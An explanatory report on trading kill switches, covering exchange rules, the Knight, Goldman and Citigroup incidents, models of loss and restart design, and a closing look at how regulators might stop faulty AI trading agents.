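The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) has a similar system under its Rule 7.19, with three differences according to the notice. Its gross measure includes orders that NYSE routes to another exchange on arrival, which Nasdaq's leaves out. A firm can set limits for subdivisions of an MPID, so three desks that share one code can each have their own. NYSE also allows more than one limit at once, whereas Nasdaq does not. The SEC approved the BZX and NYSE rule changes in April 2020, and Nasdaq filed its amendment that June. The stock exchanges therefore had similar tools seven years after their joint statement, but the same limit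 can still work differently on each exchange.

The CFTC regulates the Cboe Futures Exchange (CFE), best known for futures on the VIX volatility index. A member or its clearing firm can trigger CFE's kill switch, but only the exchange's trade desk can reset it within the same trading segment (part of the trading day). Unlike CME's rule for kills a firm triggers itself, this makes it harder for a trader under pressure to restart a program before anyone has found the fault. However, a firm that triggers the switch by mistake, or wants to sell a position the faulty program built up, has to reach the trade desk first.

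The table compares the kill switches that fully stop trading when a firm, its clearing member or a preset limit triggers them. At all three exchanges, the exchange's own staff must restore trading.

| | Nasdaq, shares | Nasdaq, options | Cboe Futures Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Total exceeds a preset dollar limit | Message from the member | Instruction from the member or its clearing firm |
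| Who may pull it | The firm, or a clearing member it has authorised, by lowering the limit | The member | The member or its clearing firm |
| What is cancelled | All open orders under the MPID, except locked auction orders and orders routed elsewhere | The member's open orders | The member's open orders |
| Who may lift it | Nasdaq staff, at the request of the firm or its clearing member | Nasdaq staff, at the member's request | The trade desk, within the same trading segment |
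| Is use optional? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

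## How often kill switches have been used

The number of kill switches does not show how often they are used, because US firms can decline the switches that Nasdaq and Cboe offer, and EU law requires a firm to have a switch without specifying when to use it. The main UK and EU reviews of trading controls do not give a count of uses either. An exchange's filing or a trade association's survey may contain a partial figure, but the detailed public evidence comes from a few failures that ended in fines.

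### What regulators have asked firms

The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request about its review of ten principal trading firms, contains no figures on kill switches. The FCA disclosed that it had asked two firms for attestations and had made no further data requests since finishing the review.

In 2024, ESMA and national regulators jointly examined firms' pre-trade controls. According to *Mind the Gaps*, Deloitte's guide to the resulting briefing, they aimed to understand how firms comply with the rules on these controls, assess whether firms apply the controls adequately across the EU, and find where more guidance would help. Because the examination focused on checks on outgoing orders, the regulators had little reason to count the orders firms cancelled later.

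The Chicago Fed's 2012 interviews are the closest thing to an estimate of how often kill switches are used. The Chicago Fed found that out-of-control algorithms were common among the exchanges and firms it interviewed, but it did not establish how often a kill switch stopped them.

### Who holds the records

Trading venues and firms each hold part of the data on kill switch use. Nasdaq counts the orders its equity kill switch cancels, BrokerTec's staff documented each cancellation, and CME's administrators can see when trading firms and clearing members use its kill switch. A firm can find uses of its own switch in its order logs, but RTS 6 does not require it to report them. A regulator could request all these records and add them up.

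A count of kill switch uses would first have to define a single use. In the earlier example of seven sessions on Globex, one faulty program led to three kills. A total could also include tests, precautionary kills and automatic cutoffs at a dollar limit. A high figure might mean that a firm's algorithms often fail, or that its staff stop them early.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight lost control of SMARS, its automated router for share orders. SMARS split "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system into smaller "child" orders for exchanges and other venues. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

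In July 2012, Knight was preparing SMARS for a new programme for retail orders at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed trades to determine when Power Peg should stop, and it did not retest the function afterwards. The technician who installed the new code in 2012 missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

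| Time on 1 August 2012 (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8.01 a.m. | Knight's system starts emailing staff about a "Power Peg disabled" error, and sends 97 such messages before the market opens |
| 9.30 a.m. | The market opens and the eighth server sends child orders without counting the trades already made; senior staff see large positions building up |
| 9.30 to about 10.15 a.m. | Staff look for the fault while SMARS keeps trading, and remove the new code from the seven sound servers |
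| About 10.15 a.m. | Knight stops sending the orders |

Removing the new code made things worse, because the seven servers then began running Power Peg as well. In all, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per order.

The emails gave Knight 89 minutes to find the fault before the firm lost any money. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, depended on people watching it. It did not generate alerts about the firm's exposure or display the limits that applied, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

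Knight's unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit. The firm's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the account would have passed its limit almost at once, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders.

Knight had automatic stops in other systems. One trading group's system shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. After a mistake with test data cost the firm nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight also changed the quoting system involved so that it stopped quoting after its first trade. But the SEC found no procedure for halting the SMARS router when it malfunctioned, and no clear guidance for technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. The criticism about guidance implies that staff could have disconnected SMARS but did not know when to do so. The SEC does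 not say who stopped the orders, or how.

Cancelling the orders already on the book would have achieved little unless Knight also blocked the router's output.

When the orders stopped, Knight was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It eventually lost more than $460 million on them, compared with the $440 million reported in 2012. Assuming the positions built up evenly, stopping SMARS after five minutes would have left Knight with about $740 million to unwind instead of $6.65 billion. At the same percentage loss, it would have lost about $51 million.

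WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay $12 Million* describes the case as the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Goldman Sachs, August 2013

Knight had no automatic stop on its router. A year later Goldman Sachs had one on its options orders, and an employee overrode it.

Goldman had introduced a system to match its own internal options orders with orders from clients. The internal orders should have gone to an exchange only if a client's order matched them. According to the SEC (2015), a configuration error turned them into live orders on 20 August 2013 and priced every one at $1. The National Law Review's *Bridging Week* (2015) reports the SEC's finding that the employee who configured the software did not fully understand the new order flow, and that nobody had adequately reviewed his work.

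The system sent about 16,000 of these orders to exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began. Goldman's price checks were much looser at that time of day than during regular hours. The SEC found that tighter checks would have stopped thousands of the orders.

Goldman also had its own "circuit breakers", which automatically blocked the firm's outgoing options messages when too many left at once, rather than halting a market as an exchange's circuit breaker does. The flood of orders triggered them, as Goldman intended, but an employee then lifted several by hand. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that he worked in "Mission Control", the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems. He believed he had the authority to lift the blocks, and nobody objected.

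SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a lawyer's summary of the order, gives the sequence:

- Before the market opened, control staff repeatedly lifted the blocks.
- Also before the opening, Goldman stopped creating the orders and began cancelling those it had sent.
- When the market opened, some of the orders were still in place and began to trade.
- Staff continued to lift the blocks for two minutes after the opening.

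Goldman found the fault and began cancelling the orders before regular trading started, but did not finish. It could have withdrawn them before most had a chance to trade. Within minutes of the opening, about 1.5 million contracts, representing 150 million shares, had traded.

Three months later, the options exchanges said they already had kill switches. In its account, the SEC does not mention any use of one by Goldman or an exchange that morning, so the account does not show whether Goldman had access to one or whether using it would have been faster.

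According to SEC Actions, Goldman faced a potential loss of $500 million but lost about $38 million, because the exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under their rules on clearly erroneous trades. Most of Knight's trades had stood because prices had not moved far enough for the equivalent rules to apply. Goldman's options orders all carried the same obviously wrong price, so the exchanges had better grounds to intervene. Its smaller loss is therefore mostly evidence that these rules worked, and doesn't show that Goldman's own controls did.

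The SEC also found that Goldman had not properly circulated its policies on the blocks, and that the employees responsible did not fully understand them. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. When one person can lift a block without a second approval, the safeguard depends on that person knowing why the block is there. The PRA later said it expects firms to name in writing who may restart trading, which addresses this weakness.

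### Citigroup, May 2022

Knight's and Goldman's failures began with software, but the one at Citigroup's London broker began when a trader typed a number into the wrong box. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) both cover the Citigroup incident, which happened on the morning of a UK bank holiday.

The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but entered 58 million as the number of index units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket was worth $444 billion. Because a data feed was down, one field on the screen used a price of minus 1. It displayed minus 58 million, which looked right to the trader. Other fields showed the true value.

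| Time on 2 May 2022 (London) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8.48 a.m. | The desk that monitors in-house algorithmic orders hands its duties to another desk because its staff are on leave |
| 8.54 a.m. | The trader starts entering the basket |
| 8.56 a.m. | A single pop-up displays 711 warnings, of which 18 are visible without scrolling; the trader overrides every warning that permits it |
| 40 seconds after 8.56 a.m. | An algorithm starts selling, and the monitoring screen begins to show 284 alerts about unusually large orders |
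| 9.07 a.m. | The trader checks a risk screen and notices that something is wrong |
| 30 seconds after 9.10 a.m. | The trader cancels the basket "after several attempts" |
| 9.31 a.m. | A second monitoring team emails the covering desk about the problem |

Citigroup's automatic controls stopped most of the basket. Limits that the trader could not override removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. The trading system rejected another seven, worth $7 billion, because of missing data and closed markets. Once the algorithm had started, four further controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. That left 42 orders worth $24.6 billion still able to trade when the trader cancelled them. The algorithm was spreading its sales over the whole day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares by then.

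A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup had used one in New York since 2013 but had not introduced it on the London desk.

The trader cancelled the basket. The notices do not describe anyone using a separate kill switch, although an annex to the FCA's notice lists the duty to have kill functionality. Citigroup probably had a switch for at least part of its electronic share trading. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, internal auditors had warned in June 2018 that unresolved problems could prevent the firm from effectively monitoring "kill switch activation and business resumption". Managers planned to fix the problems by February 2019. The notices do not explain who could operate the switch in May 2022, whether it covered this basket, or why the trader needed several attempts.

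The covering desk had the 284 alerts on its screen but did not escalate them. Its staff phoned other trading desks and searched the newswires to find out why European share prices were falling. Their own firm's orders were probably contributing to the fall, but they learned of Citigroup's part only after the trader had cancelled the basket. The second monitoring team saw only 8 of the 234 suspensions caused by excessive message rates, because its system filtered out the rest. The team received no reply to its email and followed up four hours later.

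The covering desk could also have made matters worse, because it could resume suspended orders. Someone there could have lifted any of the 242 suspensions by mistake, as Goldman's employee had lifted his firm's blocks.

Cancelling the basket did not reverse the $1.4 billion of sales, about 24 times the amount the trader had meant to sell. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA and the PRA fined it a total of about £61.6 million. The PRA's fine also covered failings since 2018.

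### The runaway router of May 2021

The PRA's notice also describes a less familiar incident in which Citigroup did stop a runaway program. A client had sent the firm an order in one company's shares to be executed by algorithm. At 2.27 p.m. the exchange noticed that Citigroup's router was sending about 600 orders a second in those shares, and told the firm. An IT support team asked the electronic trading desk for approval and then manually cancelled the parent order, which stopped any further child orders. The team finished by 2.45 p.m.

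By then the router had generated 1,066,493 orders. At 600 a second, that would have taken about 30 minutes, so the fault probably began around 2.15 p.m., some 12 minutes before the exchange spotted it. The router would have sent about 650,000 of the orders in the next 18 minutes.

Four months earlier, Citigroup had switched off a set of checks in the router because another system already performed them. A software bug also disabled the control against duplicate orders. That control would have warned the firm's risk staff, so they received no warning.

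In its notice, the Prudential Regulation Authority calls the stop a "manual cancel action", but it had much the same effect as a kill switch for one client order. A second team had to approve it, as a written kill procedure might require. The exchange may have had grounds to cancel the orders itself as erroneous duplicates, but the notice does not record that it did so or explain why it left Citigroup to cancel them.

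### How long people took to notice and act

The Citigroup and Knight cases show separately how long people took to notice a fault and how long they took to stop it.

| Incident | From first faulty order to someone noticing | From noticing to stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Almost none, since senior staff saw the positions at the opening | About 45 minutes |
| Citigroup, 2021 | About 12 minutes (estimated) | Up to 18 minutes |
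| Citigroup, 2022 | About 10 minutes | About 3½ minutes |

The Goldman accounts do not give clock times for these stages, but Goldman evidently noticed the problem before the opening and ran out of time while cancelling.

Knight's staff knew within moments that something was wrong and spent the next 45 minutes trying to repair the system while it traded. A faster cancel button would not have helped much unless someone had first decided to stop trading without knowing the cause. At Citigroup in May 2022, most of the delay came before anyone understood that the orders were the bank's own. The alerts had appeared within seconds, as RTS 6 requires, but nobody acted on them.

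The delay in cancelling also added to the sales. Citigroup sold an average of about $1.7 million of shares a second that morning. At that rate, it sold about $350 million of the $1.4 billion in the three and a half minutes between the trader noticing the problem and cancelling the basket. Part of that time was spent finding the error in the order system and part on failed attempts to cancel. A kill switch that worked the first time would have shortened the delay.

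### Why the public record is unrepresentative

Regulators publish cases when a firm has broken a rule, usually after visible damage. If a trader stops a faulty algorithm after ten seconds and the firm loses $20,000, the public is unlikely to hear of it.

Published cases can show how a stop goes wrong, but readers cannot use them to work out how often kill switches succeed. Suppose firms use kill switches 100 times in a year, containing the fault early in 97 cases and acting too late and disrupting the market in three. If regulators bring cases over only those three, the public sees three failures and no successes, just as it would if firms had used their switches only three times and failed each time.

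Smaller failures such as the 2021 incident usually stay hidden. The PRA described that incident in its notice, along with others from 2018 and 2020, as background to the penalty, which followed a review prompted by the much larger error of May 2022. In its order, the SEC likewise cited Knight's $7.5 million loss in 2011 as a warning the firm should have heeded before its larger failure in August 2012. The regulators might never have described these smaller failures in public if the larger ones had not followed.

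There are also few cases. 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers whose member Tom Ogg advised the PRA, describes the Citigroup action as the regulator's first under its Algorithmic Trading Rules. All three firms were large brokers. Smaller firms trading their own money may have different faults, and may find it easier to stop all trading because they have no client orders to consider.

Regulators also focus their investigations on breaches they can charge. The SEC brought its two cases under the market access rule, so its findings cover missing limits and poor testing in detail but leave out who finally stopped Knight's orders. The FCA's findings against Citigroup likewise concern limits, warnings and monitoring. A firm may therefore have used a kill switch even if the regulator didn't mention one.

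Enforcement findings are also slow to appear. The SEC published its findings on Knight more than 14 months after the incident and on Goldman after 22 months, and the UK regulators took just over two years with Citigroup. At that pace, an incident from 2025 might not become public until 2027. None of these cases concerns an incident after May 2022, and neither the FCA's 2025 review nor ESMA's 2026 briefing describes a firm using a kill switch in a live incident between 2023 and 2026. Some of that gap may be due to the delay, and more of it may be due to successful stops that never led to a case.

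Unnecessary stops are also missing from the enforcement record. If a clearing member shuts down several healthy firms by mistake, or a firm cancels the orders that were hedging its shares, the firms involved may bear the entire cost. They have little reason to publicise it, and a regulator may find no breach to charge. The record therefore doesn't show the rate of false alarms, which a firm would need to know before deciding how readily its staff should use the switch.

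## Firm-held and venue-held switches compared

The Knight and Citigroup cases showed how long people took to notice a fault and how long they then took to stop it. Dividing that delay further makes it possible to compare a firm-held switch, operated by the firm that sent the orders, with a venue-held switch, which runs on the venue's own systems.

### Where the time goes

As a first approximation, the loss from a runaway algorithm is:

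loss = rate of damage × (time to detect + time to decide + time to transmit + time to cancel)

Detection ends when a person or a program identifies the orders as wrong, and the decision ends when someone with authority gives the instruction to stop. Transmission is the time the instruction takes to reach the system that carries it out. Cancellation is the time that system takes to cancel the resting orders and block new ones.

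Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, or about $170,000 a second. Senior staff saw the positions at the opening, but nearly all of the 45 minutes passed before anyone decided to stop. Cutting the time for transmission and cancellation from five seconds to zero would have saved less than $1 million.

The formula assumes a constant rate of damage, but at Knight the rate varied. Knight's attempted repair added to the flow of bad orders, and its trading moved prices. The SEC found that in 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20 per cent of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 per cent. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight accounted for more than half the volume.

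The longer a firm keeps buying and pushing up the price, the more it pays for each share and the more shares it must later sell. If the price rises in proportion to the number of shares bought, the loss grows with the square of the time spent buying. Stopping Knight halfway through would then have cut its loss to a quarter, about $115 million, rather than the $230 million the simple formula gives.

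With other faults, most of the damage comes early. Many of Goldman's mispriced options orders traded within minutes of the opening, so a stop half an hour later would probably have saved little. After a stop, the firm still has to sell or buy back whatever it has accumulated, which also affects the loss.

### Which delays each switch shortens

The table applies Knight's average rate to four ways of stopping. The times are illustrative, and the telephone request takes the same four minutes as in the BrokerTec example.

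| Way of stopping | Detect | Decide | Transmit | Cancel | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own switch | 60 s | 120 s | 1 s | 4 s | 185 s | $31 million |
| Venue's switch, requested by phone | 60 s | 120 s | 240 s | 1 s | 421 s | $72 million |
| Venue's switch, operated by the firm online | 60 s | 120 s | 10 s | 1 s | 191 s | $32 million |
| Venue's automatic limit of $100 million | 40 s | 0 s | 0 s | 1 s | 41 s | $7 million |

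A firm-held switch can speed up the decision to cancel because the firm's staff can check internally whether the orders were intended, whereas venue staff usually have to call the firm first. But the firm's cancellations reach the venue quickly only while its gateway works. If a faulty program has flooded the gateway, they may take minutes to get through.

A venue-held switch bypasses the gateway and acts directly on the order book, which reduces the time needed to transmit the stop and cancel orders. The firm loses that time saving if it has to request the stop by phone. A venue-held switch can also reduce detection time if the venue's staff notice the fault before the firm does, as the exchange did with Citigroup's router in 2021.

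An automatic trigger needs no decision time, but it detects a fault only when the algorithm reaches the limit, so a higher limit makes it slower. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a $100 million limit on its trading would have tripped within about 40 seconds if all of it had gone through one venue. A $500 million limit could have taken 200 seconds, longer than the three minutes the people in the first row take to notice the fault and decide to stop.

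A firm can run an automatic trigger on its own systems too, and there it can count trades on every venue.

Tight limits produce more false alarms. BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren't a "big red easy button"* (2012) reports that Lou Steinberg of TD Ameritrade wanted exchanges and market makers, in some cases, to have a "human discussion" about unusual trading before anyone shut a firm off. The Industry Working Group suggested adjusting the limits to overall trading volume, so that an ordinary firm would not trip its limit on a busy day.

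The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what each one costs. In the table, the automatic limit saves about $24 million compared with the firm's own switch. If an unnecessary stop costs $200,000, the limit saves money overall as long as it produces fewer than about 120 false alarms for every fault of Knight's size. Neither the cost of a false alarm nor its frequency is public, so an outsider cannot say where a particular firm should set its limit.

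### What the firm and the venue can see

Only the firm knows what its orders are for. Suppose it buys €50 million of shares on one venue and sells €50 million of index futures on another as a hedge. Staff at the futures venue see only a participant selling very fast. If they stop the selling halfway, the firm holds €25 million of unhedged shares, and a 4 per cent fall in their price costs it €1 million.

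High activity is an unreliable sign of a fault for the same reason. The Futures Industry Association (FIA) noted in 2013 that 100 orders a second might be a warning sign at one firm and acceptable at another. It also warned that CME's credit control does not measure a customer's full exposure.

A firm may have the relevant information, but the right people or programs may be unable to use it. The SEC found that one part of Knight's order system had recognised that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. The account that collected the unwanted trades also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Each exchange could accurately count the trades on its own book, but could not know that they came from only 212 customer orders.

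The venue has less information than the firm, but it can keep monitoring trading when the firm's systems fail. The Managed Funds Association (2013), which represents hedge funds and managed futures firms, argued for real-time controls at both the clearing member and the trading venue because trouble arises when a participant's own controls fail or its software malfunctions. This would also have meant fewer rules for its members, but Knight's experience supports the argument that a firm's controls can fail together with its trading software.

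Firms and venues can share some of their information. The Industry Working Group recommended that firms compare their records with the exchanges' drop copies as early as possible. These reports travel by a separate route from the orders, so a firm can still learn what it has traded when its main system is giving wrong figures.

A clearing member can see the accounts it guarantees but may know little about the strategy behind them. The FIA wanted brokers' kill switches to be precise enough to stop one client without affecting the others. It noted that exchanges identify trading sessions and operators differently, so a broker relying on an exchange's tool has to check that the tool will stop only the intended customer.

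### Who pays for stopping

After an unnecessary stop, the firm may be left with unhedged positions, lose its place in the order queue, or fail to quote prices during the hours it has promised a venue. Its staff may therefore hesitate to use the switch when they are unsure whether anything is wrong.

Suppose they can stop now at a cost of C, or keep trading for t seconds while they investigate. If p is the probability of a real fault and r the rate of damage, stopping is cheaper when:

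p × r × t > C

If the fault is real, another minute of trading costs about $10 million at Knight's average rate of loss. If an unnecessary stop costs $1 million, the firm should stop as soon as it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a fault, rather than wait until it is sure, which will usually be too late.

The calculation leaves out losses to others. The SEC found that Knight's trading gave some market participants worse prices than they would otherwise have received and gave others better prices. If outsiders stood to lose as much as the firm, they would want it to stop at a probability of 5 per cent. These potential losses are one argument for letting someone other than the firm pull the switch. At the SEC's 2012 roundtable, according to BusinessTech, Mary Schapiro rejected the suggestion that stopping was simply a "commercial" decision for each firm, because the integrity of the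 market was also at stake.

The clearing member has the opposite bias, because it has to cover the losses if the firm defaults but earns only fees if the firm's trading succeeds. It therefore has reason to stop a firm it doubts early, perhaps earlier than is good for the firm or the market, although fear of losing the client gives it a reason to wait. At Nasdaq, a firm has some protection against an overcautious clearing member because it can see the limits the clearing member sets and take back control of them, according to the SEC's 2025 notice.

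A venue that wrongly stops a firm may face a claim for damages, and the firm may take its business elsewhere. If the venue lets a faulty algorithm continue, it earns fees on the extra trades while other members suffer from the disorder. The venue therefore has an incentive to wait, at least until the disorder threatens its own systems or reputation.

Limits agreed in advance make it easier for a venue to defend its decision against the charge that it acted arbitrarily. Under the Industry Working Group's plan, brokers would have set their limits with the exchange, which would simply have enforced them. The group also opposed giving exchanges more discretion over which trades to undo, because uncertainty could make disruptions worse. However, a fixed limit can oblige the venue to stop a firm that is trading normally.

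### Whether venue switches make firms careless

A firm may spend less on catching a runaway algorithm if the exchange will catch it anyway. The trading firm Citadel answered this concern in its reply to a 2013 CFTC consultation, quoted in Markets Media's *Futures Industry Responds to CFTC Concept Release*. It argued that exchange switches do not replace a firm's own controls and are a "necessary back-stop", because nobody can be sure that every firm will spend enough on monitoring and testing.

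Citadel's reply shows why a backstop is useful, but not that firms will keep up their own controls once they have one. There are better reasons to expect this: the firm pays for everything it trades before the switch trips, and it remains legally responsible for its own controls. A venue can add to the pressure by recording each time it has to step in and considering this when it next assesses the member, as BrokerTec did.

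Markets Media's *Kill Switches Stir Controversy* raises a related objection, that the switches may treat the symptoms of a problem but not its cause. A kill switch doesn't repair software, but stopping trading first would have given Knight's staff time to find the cause without adding to the loss.

The objection does apply to what firms do after using a kill switch. The SEC criticised Knight for responding to earlier errors with changes meant to stop only the exact problem that had occurred. A firm that restarts without looking for wider weaknesses would repeat that mistake.

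### When a stop disturbs the market

Traders routinely cancel orders. *Limit Order Books* (2010), a survey of research on exchange order books, reports that in several markets about 70 to more than 80 per cent of orders ended in cancellation. In one study of currency trading, the figure was over 99.99 per cent. Traders usually replace the orders they cancel, but a kill switch removes many at once and may stop the firm from replacing them.

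The effect depends on how much of the order book belongs to the firm. Suppose other traders are offering to buy a share at these prices, and one market maker placed most of the orders nearest the top:

| Price | Shares wanted before the kill | Shares wanted after the kill |
|---|---|---|
| €20.00 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| €19.90 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| €19.50 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Before the kill switch is triggered, an investor can sell 3,000 shares at €20. Afterwards, the investor sells 1,000 at each of three prices and receives €19.80 on average, with the last trade 2.5 per cent below the first. If the market maker had bid for only 100 shares at each price, losing its bids would not have affected this sale.

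No published study appears to measure what happens to a market after someone uses a kill switch. The closest historical case is the flash crash of May 2010. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) describes how several high-frequency firms stopped trading because they suspected problems with their market data. Each had good reason to be cautious, but share prices became highly erratic when they withdrew together while other investors kept trading. More than 20,000 trades were later cancelled as clearly erroneous. Because the market was already falling and several firms withdrew at once, the episode is better evidence about many simultaneous stops than about a single one.

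The Managed Funds Association used the same episode to argue against a rule that would make all algorithms pause after a volatility alert. It thought even a one-second pause for everyone could create or worsen a shortage of buyers and sellers. A switch that stops only one firm avoids this problem unless several firms use theirs for the same reason.

*Rock around the Clock* (2014) studied cancellations in a computer simulation of fast and slow traders. When the fast traders cancelled orders at a high rate, prices were more volatile and flash crashes were more frequent, but prices also recovered from each crash faster. The simulation treated cancellation as a regular part of trading, so it supports the general concern about orders disappearing but doesn't show how large the effect of using a kill switch once would be.

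The mathematical model in *Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023) counts both immediate trades and cancellations as using up liquidity, the market's capacity to absorb orders. When liquidity falls to a set minimum, trading halts, and the order or cancellation that caused the halt takes effect only in part. If liquidity stood at 1,000 units and the minimum was 400, a kill switch used to cancel orders for 800 units could remove only 600. The other 200 would stay on the book during the halt.

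A venue with such a rule would protect other traders but disadvantage the firm trying to withdraw. It would also make it harder for the firm to cancel all its orders immediately, a capability RTS 6 requires. The paper acknowledges that measuring liquidity from real order books is difficult, and its halt rule is a modelling assumption, not a tested exchange design.

These findings justify care in deciding how much trading to stop, but a faulty algorithm left running also disturbs the market, as Knight's did in dozens of stocks. The FIA advised using a kill switch only after all other controls have failed. That is sensible if it means that firms should rely first on automatic checks that prevent bad orders, but staff who take it to mean trying every other remedy while the orders continue may lose as much time as Knight did.

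### Who should restart trading

It makes sense to let any one of several people stop trading but to require more than one to restart it, because an unnecessary stop usually does limited harm, while restarting too early sets the original fault running again.

The CFTC described a design of this kind in its 2013 consultation, two years before it proposed Regulation AT. A firm's kill switch would have cancelled its orders and blocked new ones until authorised people at both the firm and the exchange allowed trading to resume. Restarting after a stop by a clearing member or an exchange would also have required agreement from people at both ends. The CFTC specified "natural persons", so software could not have consented. The CFTC was asking for comments and did not adopt the design as a rule. Nasdaq and CFE also involve exchange staff in restarts.

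The person who stopped the algorithm usually knows most about the reason, but may also have to answer for the lost business, and a trading desk that is earning nothing will press to resume trading quickly. If that person has to explain the problem to a colleague before restarting it, the colleague may notice that nobody has found the cause. Goldman's employee lifted his firm's blocks without any such check.

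Exchange staff can confirm that the caller has authority and that the old orders have left the book, but they can't inspect the firm's code. Their consent to resume trading shows that the firm has an explanation, which may still be wrong. The firm's risk staff are better placed to test that explanation, provided they do not report to the desk that wants to trade.

Separating the two roles makes less sense when a clearing member has stopped a firm because it doubts the firm can pay. Lifting the kill then depends on whether the clearing member is still willing to guarantee the firm's trades, and only the clearing member can decide that. This is a good reason for CME's rule that a firm cannot lift its clearing member's kill.

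An exception for orders that reduce risk, which the CFTC also asked about in 2013, is hard to design because the venue cannot see a firm's positions elsewhere. If a firm has bought 500 contracts by mistake and has already sold 500 elsewhere as a hedge, selling 500 on the venue would close its position there but increase its total risk. Someone at the firm therefore has to confirm that each such order reduces its total exposure.

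Firms can also restart gradually. The FIA recommended introducing important software changes with tighter risk limits and restricted market access at first. A repair made after a kill is a software change, so the same precaution suits a restart. The FIA also advised firms to have a backup way to trade, which could let staff manage positions by hand while the algorithm stays off.

### Why the rules use several layers

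Suppose a firm's switch fails to contain one in ten faults, and the venue's fails to contain one in five. If the failures are unrelated, both switches fail in one case in 50. The Industry Working Group had this in mind when it asked for "multiple, independent, coordinated and overlapping risk checks".

The two switches work best together when they are independent, meaning that the venue watches for faults itself and can act without the firm's systems or consent. If the venue acts only when the firm calls, both switches fail whenever nobody at the firm notices the fault. A venue-enforced limit also fails if the firm chooses it and sets it far too high.

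In its consultation, the CFTC asked whether firms, clearing members and exchanges all needed a kill switch. The objection to duplication is strongest for pre-trade controls, because each additional check may delay every order. A manual kill switch adds no delay until someone uses it, but it costs money to build, test and staff.

The right balance between layers also depends on how orders reach the market. The FIA would place more controls at the firm and the exchange when an algorithm connects directly to the exchange, and more at the broker when orders pass through the broker's systems. Every layer is still needed, because each can act when a different part of the chain has failed.

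Even when every layer works, no single venue can stop a firm across all venues. In the earlier example of 4,000 orders on five venues, Venue 1 can cancel only its own 1,500. The other 2,500 stay in the market, and a router that Venue 1 has blocked may send its next orders to the other four venues.

Dividing trades among venues also weakens automatic limits. If Knight had spread its trading evenly over five exchanges, each with a $100 million limit, the limits might not have tripped for about 200 seconds. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $34 million by then, compared with $7 million if all the trades had counted towards one limit.

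A clearing member can stop a firm on several of CME Group's exchanges at once, but only on those where it guarantees the firm's trades.

The Industry Working Group proposed that an exchange could confidentially notify other exchanges after halting a firm. The proposal needed more study, partly because not every firm is a member of every exchange. A notice would help other exchanges detect the problem sooner, but each would still have to decide whether to act.

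The group's longer-term idea was a single control at DTCC, but in 2012 DTCC's clearing house did not receive all trades in real time, because some firms netted their trades against each other before reporting them. The clearing house had proposed near-real-time reporting in 2006, and the SEC was still reviewing the proposal in 2012. Even with prompt reports, a clearing house would see only completed trades, not the orders still waiting on each exchange.

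The CFTC asked whether a central "credit hub" for futures, which would store customers' credit limits, could also hold a kill switch for several markets. The FIA replied that credit controls were not suited to stopping a malfunctioning trading system and preferred controls at the firm, the broker and the exchange. A central switch would also make mistakes more harmful, because a wrong instruction would cancel a firm's hedges in all those markets at once. Without a central switch, a firm whose own switch has failed has to ask each venue separately to cancel its orders.

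## Stopping AI agents that trade or transact

An AI agent that trades on an exchange sends its orders through the same gateways as any other algorithm, so the existing kill switches can cancel them. Those switches are less useful if many firms' agents go wrong at the same time, or if an agent buys goods and moves money outside an exchange. The Bank of England has begun to consider both cases.

### The Bank of England's position

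Trading firms currently use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, according to *Agents of change*, a speech by the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability (Breeden, 2026). She based this on a practitioners' review, not a count of live systems, and warned that it could change quickly. She also thought that having a person approve every action an agent takes, known as a "human in the loop", was unlikely to be realistic.

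In a Reuters report, Seers (2026) called the speech a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April the Bank had already rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank also said then that it would test whether AI agents "herd", meaning that they all buy or sell at once.

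Breeden said one question for that work is whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose such a tool or describe how it would work. Exchanges already have circuit breakers, but a stop aimed at one faulty model would be new.

Suppose 40 firms trade a share and ten of them use the same AI model, which misreads a news story and starts selling. A kill switch used on one firm leaves the other nine selling. A circuit breaker stops all ten, but it also stops the 30 firms that don't use the model. To stop only the ten, the venue would have to know which orders came from the model, and the order labels under RTS 6 may not show that.

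Even with that information, a venue might stop too few firms. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a forum for financial firms, technology companies and academics, warned that similar models from different suppliers could make the same errors (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, October 2025). The venue might also remove so many bids that other sellers had few buyers.

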